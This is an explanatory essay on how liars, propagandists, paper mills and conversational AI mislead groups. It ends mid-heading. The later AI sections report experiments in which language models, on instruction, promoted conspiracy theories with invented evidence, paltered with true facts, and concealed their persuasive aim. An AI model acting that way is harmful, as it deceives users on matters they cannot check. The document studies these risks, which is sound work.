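In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether a medicine works, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average about 61 will vote correctly, and the number seldom drops below the 51 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

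Suppose ten of the 101 voters are replaced with liars who know the answer and always vote the wrong way. The other 91 must still supply 51 correct votes, which they do only about 81 per cent of the time. With 20 liars the figure is about 34 per cent, so the majority is usually wrong even though four-fifths of the group is honest.

The table compares those 20 liars with other people who might take their places.

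| Who replaces 20 of the 101 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 98% |
| 20 liars who all vote for the wrong answer | 34% |
| 20 people who vote at random | 95% |
| 20 partisans, ten for each answer | 97% |
| 20 liars whom the others recognise and ignore | 97% |

In this vote, 20 people who don't care about the answer do very little harm, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. Liars do much more harm because they all push the result in the same direction. This contrasts with Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies. The last row suggests that the liars hurt the group because it doesn't know which votes to ignore, and that losing those 20 people's knowledge makes little difference.

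If honest members are right with probability p, a large group will usually get the right answer only while the share of liars is below

1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is about 17 per cent liars when p, the chance that an honest member is right, is 0.6. It rises to 44 per cent when p is 0.9 and falls to 9 per cent when p is 0.55, so it takes fewer liars to mislead a group on questions that honest people find hard. Above the limit, a bigger group with the same share of liars is even more likely to be wrong.

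All this assumes that there are only two answers, that honest members are equally able and judge independently, and that the liars know the truth and never persuade anybody. The last assumption makes the group look harder to mislead than it is. If 20 honest members copy one liar they trust, he controls 21 votes and the majority is right less than 30 per cent of the time. Someone who secretly runs 20 accounts in an online poll could have much the same effect.

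### How a network of researchers learns

A vote happens once, whereas doctors and scientists keep testing things and comparing results. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of this process, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied to science. In one version, doctors have an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works either 55 or 45 per cent of the time. They don't know which, but it is in fact 55. The simulation then runs in rounds:

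1. Each doctor has some degree of confidence, random at first, that the new treatment is better.
2. Doctors who think it probably is better try it on, say, ten patients. The rest use the old treatment and learn nothing new.
3. The doctors share their results with their contacts in the network.
4. Everyone updates their confidence by Bayes' theorem.

Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. A doctor who starts at 50 per cent and hears of six successes and four failures moves to about 60 per cent. The rounds stop when everyone is more than 99 per cent sure of the new treatment, or when everyone prefers the old one and so nobody tests the new one. Unlucky early results can lead to the second outcome even without a deceiver.

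### A propagandist who never lies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds two kinds of agent to this model. Policymakers listen to some of the scientists but run no experiments, and they start out sceptical of the new treatment. A propagandist tries to keep them sceptical without inventing any data. In each round, he sends them only the scientists' results in which the new treatment did worse than the old one.

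They based him on the American tobacco industry. In 1954 its research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, playing up genuine research that suited the companies, just as the advocate reports only heads. *Fake News!* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) gives a more recent example. *The Lancet* did publish an article linking vaccines to autism, but anyone who says only that leaves out that the journal retracted it in 2010 and that hundreds of later studies failed to find the link.

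In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Suppose, for example, that 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients. On average, an experiment has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a balance of +1. But about 26 per cent of experiments, or roughly five a round, have more failures than successes, and their average balance is about −3. The propagandist sends only these experiments to the policymakers, so each policymaker receives a total balance of about −16 from the propagandist each round.

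A policymaker who also hears directly from ten of the scientists gets about +10 from them, which leaves her at −6. Her odds that the new treatment is better fall by about 70 per cent in that round. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average.

Part of the propagandist's power here comes from the policymaker counting some results twice, once from the scientist and once from him. If she recognised the repeats, listening to nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that a propagandist had less influence when policymakers could not count a result twice, particularly if they listened to many scientists.

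He also depends on small experiments and small differences between treatments. The table gives the share of experiments in which the better treatment happens to fail more often than it succeeds.

| Patients in each experiment | New treatment works 55% of the time | New treatment works 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5% |
| 100 | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Almost none |

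When experiments were large enough, the propagandist had almost no unfavourable results to send, and the policymakers found the truth despite him. Adding more scientists did not reliably help. If a policymaker still listened to the same number of scientists, the additional ones mainly gave the propagandist more unfavourable results to choose from.

In another version he pays for his own honest experiments and publishes only the unfavourable ones. Suppose he has money for 1,000 patients. One big study would almost certainly favour the new treatment, but if he runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, he can publish about 450 failures. The simulations also showed that his best strategy is always to make his studies as small as he can.

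Even someone who doesn't want to mislead people can have a weaker version of this effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and never faster.

Weatherall and colleagues concluded that scientific fraud is often unnecessary for misleading the public, and riskier than selecting which real results to share. So a group can be misled without any liars. But the policymakers in the model, though they interpret each result correctly, are gullible enough to treat it as if nobody had selected it. A policymaker who knew how the propagandist chose his results could allow for that, as a listener can with the coin, and the propagandist would lose most of his power. It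 is less clear what she should do if she only suspects him. Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which seemingly sensible rules for handling unreliable sources split a group into permanently opposed camps.

### A researcher who never changes position

Propagandists can also mislead the scientists themselves. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this in 2015 by adding a researcher to a network of scientists who never changes position and whose experiments are biased towards the worse option. Weatherall and colleagues report that the honest scientists did best when they had many connections to one another. Zollman had found that, without a deceiver, sparser networks can do better, because unlucky results in one place don't lead everyone to give up on a good idea. The connections that help a group resist deceit may therefore make it more vulnerable to bad luck.

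Honest scientists in that model could also learn to ignore results that looked too unlikely, and this worked better with large experiments. Suppose the biased researcher's patients recover 35 per cent of the time. In a trial of ten he reports three or four recoveries, which an honest doctor might easily get in his own trial. In a trial of 1,000 he reports about 350, which would almost never happen by chance if the true rate were 45 or 55 per cent.

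An industry may not need a biased researcher to mislead a field. In 2017 Holman and Bruner described how drug companies funded scientists whose methods already tended to favor the companies' products. Some drugs for heart patients reduced irregular heartbeats, and studies that measured only heartbeats found them highly successful. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing people. Companies had paid for the heartbeat studies but not the studies of deaths, so sincere researchers who measured heartbeats could publish more and train more students.

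In these models, it helps if policymakers consult more scientists and count each study once. It also helps if funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or if scientists pool small studies before publishing them, so that nobody can single out the occasional study that pointed to the wrong conclusion.

### Lies that hold a group together

Some simulated lies do more good than harm, at least by one measure. In *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014) gave each agent a private opinion between −1 and +1 and let agents state a different opinion to one another. Suppose a speaker's real opinion is +0.2 and the listener is known to hold +0.6. In a half-honest society, a speaker telling a white lie says +0.4, which is closer to the listener's view, while one telling an antisocial lie says −0.2, which is further away. Agents who have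 a friend in common always tell each other the truth.

Links grow stronger between honest agents with firm opinions, and they weaken and break when deception is combined with disagreement. Agents who lose links look for new ones.

White lies left a half-honest society with two large, close communities and weak links between them. When everyone told white lies to people outside their own circle, the network split into many small cliques of honest agents, but dishonest agents still connected them. Antisocial lies were much more destructive, and when everyone told them, almost every agent ended up alone. White lies also slightly reduced the number of agents who stayed undecided, while antisocial lies raised it.

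White lies could also help a group share what it knows by keeping its members connected. The nurse who told patients she didn't mind being called was lying to keep a useful line of communication open. But Iñiguez and colleagues measured whether the network held together, not whether its members were right, and their model has no right answer. They also partly built in the benefit of white lies by assuming that links last longer when people appear to agree.

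### When people hide what they know

The economist Timur Kuran described a case where no one sets out to mislead the group. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people under social pressure often pretend to want what others seem to want, which he called preference falsification. To be convincing, they also have to hide the facts behind their real opinion, which he called knowledge falsification. For example, an engineer who publicly supports a popular bridge project can hardly keep mentioning the cracks she saw in the foundations.

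The pressure may come from colleagues as well as from a police state, and people may partly imagine it. Each person who keeps quiet makes the popular view look better supported, so the next person has more reason to keep quiet. Some eventually believe what everyone around them appears to believe. Kuran thought that policies and customs most people privately dislike could survive for a long time this way.

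Suppose the popular answer is wrong in the vote of 101 people, and one in five of those who privately know better, about 12 people on average, vote for it anyway. Each member then votes correctly 48 per cent of the time instead of 60, and the chance of a correct majority falls to about 34 per cent, the same as with 20 determined liars. A secret ballot would undo the damage, because these people, unlike the liars, would vote honestly if it were safe.

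Knowledge falsification can also end suddenly. Suppose 100 engineers all know that a bridge is unsafe. One will say so whatever happens, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. Soon all 100 are speaking. But if the second engineer is slightly more timid and waits for two others instead of one, only the first ever speaks. An outsider would think the two groups disagreed about the bridge, though everyone in both knows it is unsafe.

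It is hard to measure how much people are hiding. In 2004 Kuran and Edward McCaffery found that Americans seemed more willing to reveal what they knew about discrimination in online surveys than in offline ones. This suggests that the setting affects what people will say, but we can't tell from it how much worse the public's knowledge is as a result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that courts, companies and legislatures should deliberately expose themselves to dissent for this reason. The members of effective altruism who kept their criticisms to themselves may be a small example of the problem.

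### Organised fraud in science

Science is one of the few fields where researchers have tried to count the deceivers. Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated research papers and sell the papers, or authorship on them, to people who need publications.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, listed 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from paper mills. The number of suspected mill papers had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers. At those rates, the mills' output would quadruple in three years while the whole literature grew by about 15 per cent. The real growth may be slower, because people have been looking harder for these papers, and Richardson and colleagues accept that the fraud may always have been large.

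They also looked for editors who let bad papers through. They identified 45 at the journal *PLOS ONE*, mostly because an improbable number of the papers these editors had accepted were later retracted or publicly criticised. The 45 made up 0.25 per cent of the journal's editors but had handled 30 per cent of the papers it retracted. The journal had also retracted papers that 25 of them had written themselves. Some concentration was guaranteed because the editors were selected partly for handling papers that were later retracted, but chance would not explain this much.

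So a few people in the right positions can let through a large share of the detected fraud. Even so, 30 per cent of the journal's retractions is only about 212 papers out of the nearly 277,000 it published.

Cancer research may be in a much worse state. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained a language model to recognise titles and abstracts that resemble those of retracted papers from paper mills (*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, 2026). The model flagged 9.87 per cent of 2.6 million cancer papers. The yearly share of papers flagged rose from about 1 per cent in the early 2000s to over 15 per cent in the early 2020s.

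In tests, the program missed 13 per cent of mill papers and wrongly flagged 1 to 4 per cent of the papers that Scancar and colleagues presumed genuine. If its error rates were the same across all cancer research, mills would account for roughly 7 to 10 per cent of it. But the presumed genuine papers came from four leading journals and a handful of countries, and genuine papers from elsewhere might look more like a mill's. If the program wrongly flagged one genuine paper in ten, it would have flagged about as many papers even if there were no mills.

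### Whether the fakes misled anyone

Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, so a fabricated paper can do more harm when a review uses it. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 reviews in the life sciences and found that 299 (0.15 per cent) used retracted articles from paper mills as evidence. About a third of the citations came after the articles had been retracted. The US government cited one of the affected reviews in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the illnesses it links to the attack on the World Trade Center.

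The 0.15 per cent figure is probably too low, since Tang and Cai could count only retracted papers. Richardson and colleagues traced suspected paper-mill papers and found that journals had retracted less than 29 per cent of them. If reviewers use the unretracted ones equally often, the true figure would be about half a per cent. Tang and Cai did not test whether the fakes had changed any review's conclusions.

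In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 3,902 meta-analyses (calculations that pool the results of several trials) that included at least one retracted clinical trial, and repeated each one without the retracted trials. The result changed direction, for example from benefit to harm, in 8.4 per cent of them, and gained or lost statistical significance in 16 per cent. Reviews whose conclusions changed substantially had contributed to 157 guideline documents.

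This is the best evidence that unreliable papers mislead careful readers, though journals had retracted these trials for various reasons, including honest error. The evidence also fits the network models, in which policymakers who listened to few scientists were easier to mislead. Similarly, a calculation based on few trials was more likely to change than one based on 20 or more.

The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network looked like an international group of scientists but was a paper mill that sold authorship. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cite its nearly 2,000 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026). Its authors cited one another and thanked a funder that did not exist, and *Beyond Retractions* (2026) concludes that the damage to the scientific record has outlasted the retractions.

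Citations from other scientists are a poorer guide to influence, because paper mills manufacture them. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles, which found that suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers.

### Where real groups differ from the models

The liars in the voting example all want the same wrong answer. Paper mills want to sell papers and often have no reason to care what the papers conclude, so they are closer to the 20 people who vote at random. That would make each fake paper less harmful than a result carefully chosen by a propagandist. But journals prefer positive findings, so the fake papers may still lean in the same direction as each other, by making treatments and genes seem to matter.

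The models can't predict what real groups will do because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them. The limit of 17 per cent, for example, depends on honest people being right 60 per cent of the time, and no one knows that figure for a parliament or a profession. Weatherall and colleagues present their simulations as evidence of what could happen, to consider alongside the historical record. That record has other explanations too. Governments might have been slow to act on smoking even without propaganda, because many doctors and legislators smoked and tobacco companies gave money to politicians.

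The models also leave out most of what people do once they catch a deceiver. Databases of scientific journals can drop a journal that publishes fakes, which makes it worthless to a mill's customers. Richardson and colleagues tracked ARDA, a company that guaranteed publication in a list of journals. One of them, a journal about caring for people with HIV, had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. One large database later dropped a third of the ARDA journals it had included in 2020, compared with 0.5 per cent of all its journals. ARDA replaced journals as they were dropped, and its list grew from 14 in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

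## Does conversational AI persuade as well with falsehoods as with truth?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can hold a conversation and produce arguments on request. It can argue with thousands of people at once for very little money, whereas a paper mill needs customers and compliant editors before its fabrications reach many readers.

Whether cheap persuasion helps or harms a group depends partly on whether true claims persuade people better than false ones. Suppose 1,000 undecided people talk to a chatbot that argues for the truth, and another 1,000 talk to one that argues for a falsehood. If the honest chatbot wins over 200 people and the dishonest one 100, the group ends up better informed on balance. If each wins over 200, the effects cancel out unless one side pays for more conversations than the other.

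If falsehoods persuade as well as truth, a convincing argument also becomes weaker evidence, much as footage does when fakes are easy to make. A listener learns little from finding one side's case convincing if the other side could have made an equally convincing one.

### More claims, and fewer of them accurate

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments on AI persuasion with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

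The researchers tried several ways to make the LLMs more persuasive. Extra training raised their effect by as much as 51 per cent. In the most successful kind, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and the system sent that one. LLMs told to give people facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

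Most of the methods that made the LLMs more persuasive also made them include more factual claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used another LLM to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of these claims, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81 per cent of the claims accurate, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

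This does not yet show that falsehoods persuade, because an LLM that has to produce a lot of claims quickly may also make more mistakes. The most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average version produced 5.6, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. People who talked to the more persuasive version therefore heard about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five, and either increase could have changed their minds.

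Two further results suggest that the inaccuracy was a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims made the AI more persuasive. They also told one model to make up its information, and this did not make it more persuasive. But the second test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

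Falsehoods do not seem to have made LLMs less persuasive in one study, though they may not have helped either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared LLMs with people who persuade for a living or for sport, including world champion debaters. The LLMs were more persuasive, apparently because they could make about 37 factual claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

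These experiments concerned political opinions, where a speaker can support a bad policy with accurate statistics or a good policy with made-up ones. A test of whether truth has an advantage needs questions where one side is right.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. The researchers checked the theories and classified 91 per cent as false and 2 per cent as true, so an LLM that argued against one was nearly always arguing for the accurate position.

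The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. In two of them, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table shows how far the model moved people's ratings and what share of its supporting claims were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
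|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two rows, the difference between promoting a theory and debunking it could easily be due to chance. The standard model's safeguards made little difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to.

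The truth had one advantage that doesn't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory tended to make many people take it slightly more seriously, while debunking more often made someone give it up.

People did not seem to hold the false claims against the model. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, perhaps because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so debunking meant contradicting them. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations where the model argued as instructed, people rated debunking slightly higher, so it is unclear which kind of conversation they prefer.

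### What the accuracy instruction changed

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it about three-fifths less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but almost as effective as before at debunking them. Part of the reason is that in 15 per cent of conversations the model did not argue for the theory it was told to promote, often because the accurate facts it had begun to present were evidence against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

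Its arguments also became weaker. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. If it had backed out as often but otherwise persuaded people as well as before, the average rise would have been about 8 points (0.852 × 11.9 − 0.148 × 14.4) instead of the actual 4.6.

That remaining effect suggests that checking each claim may not be enough. An LLM arguing that a government is hiding something can truthfully list secrets that governments have hidden before. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Philosophers use the same word when Mary misleads her boyfriend by truthfully telling him about Valentino's illness. Even without the instruction, most of what the model said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations promoting those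 theories, belief still rose by 11.5 points.

Also, someone who wants to spread a falsehood will leave the instruction out, so developers would have to build something similar into their models to protect people.

### Differences between models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested whether developers had done so. Costello and colleagues used four models with their ordinary safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results of telling each model to promote the theory.

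| Model | Conversations where it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but the other three did not. When told to debunk the theory, those three lowered belief in it by 17 to 25 points.

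Of the three models that complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and had the largest effect. This is weak evidence, because there were only three models and they differ in many other ways, but it fits the earlier finding that inventing facts does not make an LLM more persuasive.

A developer's safeguards also cover only its own models. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg said that people can tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as huge commercial ones. Someone who runs such a model can choose its instructions and training.

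### What people would pass on

A false belief does more harm to a group if people repeat it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it.

The truth had a clear advantage in changing what people would publicly support or oppose. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. After a promoting conversation, the share who would publicly support it rose by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok and by about 4 with Gemini. All three increases could be due to chance.

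This is more encouraging than the study by Gawronski and colleagues, in which people deciding what to share did no better than chance at separating true from false. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That may apply especially to conspiracy theories, which many people would be embarrassed to endorse, so a false statistic about taxes might spread more easily. The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers did not want to encourage people to publish conspiracy theories.

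### Questions with a right answer

Costello and colleagues accepted only people who had rated their theory between 25 and 75, so the results concern undecided people. People who know more about a subject may find falsehoods easier to reject.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one right and one wrong answer. Students answered 30 questions, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it.

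In the first experiment, the final conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of, and the model always disagreed with the student's answer. It persuaded 76 per cent of students when it argued for the right answer and 82 per cent when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results were different for the first conversation, which was about a question the student had answered confidently. Across the first two experiments, when the model disagreed with the student, it persuaded 84 per cent of students when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Mercier would expect this gap, since he thinks people reject falsehoods by comparing them with what they already know. But more than half of the students who had confidently given the right answer still abandoned it.

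People might also protect themselves by noticing that an adviser is usually wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the model right every time, half the time or never in the first four conversations. The table shows how often the model persuaded students in the fifth conversation.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | Students saw the right answer each time | Students never saw the right answer |
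|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who never saw the right answers trusted a model just as much whether it had been wrong four times or right four times. In a third experiment, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. A model that had always been wrong talked 48 per cent of students out of their answer if they hadn't seen the right answers to the earlier questions, compared with 21 per cent of those who had.

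A pharmacist's customers may find out that she cheated them, but people often ask an LLM about things they cannot check, such as a historical dispute, and may never learn that it misled them. If they don't find out, they won't know to trust it less, even if they use it every day.

### Whether facts do the work

Earlier experiments found that talking to an LLM reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments in which they removed possible causes one at a time. Most of the 2,193 American participants firmly believed a conspiracy theory.

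An ordinary debunking conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the LLM to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The LLM instead used stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks.

Nothing else the researchers removed made a detectable difference. The LLM still changed people's minds when participants were told that it would try to, when the conversation was presented as a debate, and when the LLM was told to inform people and not to persuade them. In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. But the first experiment could reliably detect only changes that removed more than half of the effect, so some of these features may matter a little.

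These results explain how debunking persuades people, but they don't show that it must be true to work. An LLM that promotes a conspiracy theory also offers evidence, and most people cannot tell during the conversation whether that evidence is real.

The results also suggest that more claims don't always persuade better. When the researchers asked for short replies, the LLM made a third fewer claims and lowered belief by 13.8 points, at least as much as before. Perhaps someone's belief in a particular theory rests on a few reasons, so a few relevant replies are enough, while a political opinion can rest on many.

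### Debunking when little is known

If LLMs persuade mainly through facts, they should be less persuasive just after a shocking event, when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were 472 and 1,042 Americans, respectively, who already suspected a conspiracy.

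In both experiments, people who talked to the debunking LLM lowered their belief by about 7 points more than people who chatted about an unrelated topic. The LLM also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the LLM relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked people what would change their minds, and told them to look for reliable sources.

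In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the debunker wrongly said that he had not been murdered. The researchers had told it to argue against conspiracy theories before anyone knew much about either event. If one of the theories had been true, the same instructions would have had it argue against the truth. Costello, Rabb and colleagues hope that debunking would fail in such a case, at least if evidence of the conspiracy were available, but they did not test this.

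Some evidence suggested that the conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found at his golf course. People who had talked to the debunking LLM were less likely to think the truth about this incident would be hidden. But the conversations held after Kirk's death had no clear effect on what people believed about a church shooting in Michigan. They seemed to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories a month later, though this result was no longer statistically clear once the researchers allowed for differences in who returned for the follow-up.

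### How long the effects last

Persuasion does less harm if it wears off quickly. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect.

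The effects of debunking may last longer than those of misinformation. According to *Just the Facts*, the original conspiracy experiments found that the effects had not faded substantially after two months. It is harder to say how long false beliefs last because, for ethical reasons, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not end their experiment until they had corrected everyone they had tried to mislead.

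Those corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants learned that the LLM had probably misled them, and then a second LLM corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, which left it 5.8 points lower than before the first LLM argued with them. But this correction came within minutes, and outside an experiment people may hear one much later, from a source they distrust, or not at all.

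### From paid surveys to ordinary life

LLMs can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers found that a conversation with an LLM raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. However, the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Giving people more information, for example, made LLMs better at changing opinions but not behaviour. Experiments on belief may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

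Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. An LLM raised 15p more per person than professional fundraisers, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

All the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long, and those who do may already agree with it. But people who ask an LLM for advice every day may hear its claims far more often than these participants did.

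People may resist a chatbot more if they know what it is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain. A label saying that they were talking to an AI had little effect. Showing them the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose, made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people about the LLM's aim made no clear difference, but those participants learned only that it would try to change their minds. The British participants also learned that it was supposed to conceal this, which may have given them a reason to doubt its honesty.

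The experiments also differ from public life, where someone who hears a false claim may hear an opponent challenge it. Most participants heard only one side of the argument. The fourth conspiracy experiment came closest to testing the effect of a challenge, because every participant had a second conversation in which another LLM corrected any false claims the first had made. After the corrections, belief in theories that the first LLM had promoted fell back, but the effect of debunking persisted.

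So the truth did better once someone had checked the first LLM's claims. But the contest was unequal because the second LLM spoke last and was told to be accurate. None of these experiments had people choose between two LLMs that accused each other of lying.

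## Can checking keep up when AI makes falsehoods cheap?

Full Fact, a leading British fact-checking charity, published about one fact check a day between January 2025 and March 2026, according to figures in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026). One person with an image generator can make far more fakes than that in a day.

One check can answer every copy of a claim, and many fakes are not worth checking because hardly anyone believes them, so checkers don't have to match forgers one for one. How falsehoods reach people matters more than how many there are. AI can help a deceiver make more of them, run accounts that seem to agree independently, or copy the signs readers use to recognise a careful source. Chatbots can also give people false answers without anyone intending to deceive.

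### More fakes

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 112 articles by the charity Full Fact about content that AI had made or altered, or might have. Such content accounted for 24 per cent of Full Fact's fact checks, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Thirty of the fakes described fictitious government measures, such as a £750 fine for using the heating after 9pm.

These figures are a better guide to how checkers spend their time than to how common AI fakes are, because Full Fact picks claims that seem important or popular. It was certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the cases, and almost certain in another 13. Still, the share of its checks spent on other falsehoods fell from 92 to 76 per cent.

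Most of the fakes probably did little damage. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the 112 had little or no potential to cause a specific harm. In 24 cases too few people believed the claim, in 19 the subject was trivial, and in 17 the claim was only slightly inaccurate. The other 46 could plausibly have contributed to harms such as fraud, abuse or rioting. The researchers based this judgment partly on what similar claims had led to before, so it doesn't confirm that any of the 46 caused harm.

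American political advertising changed faster. Campaigns and their supporters spent about $50,000 on AI-generated ads in 2024 and more than $187 million before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Lower costs are part of the reason for the increase in spending. A campaign ad maker quoted in International Business Times UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

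Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or serious it is.

Most forecasts are about the quality of AI-generated content. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 voters will not be able to tell AI ads from filmed ones, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

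### Accounts that only seem independent

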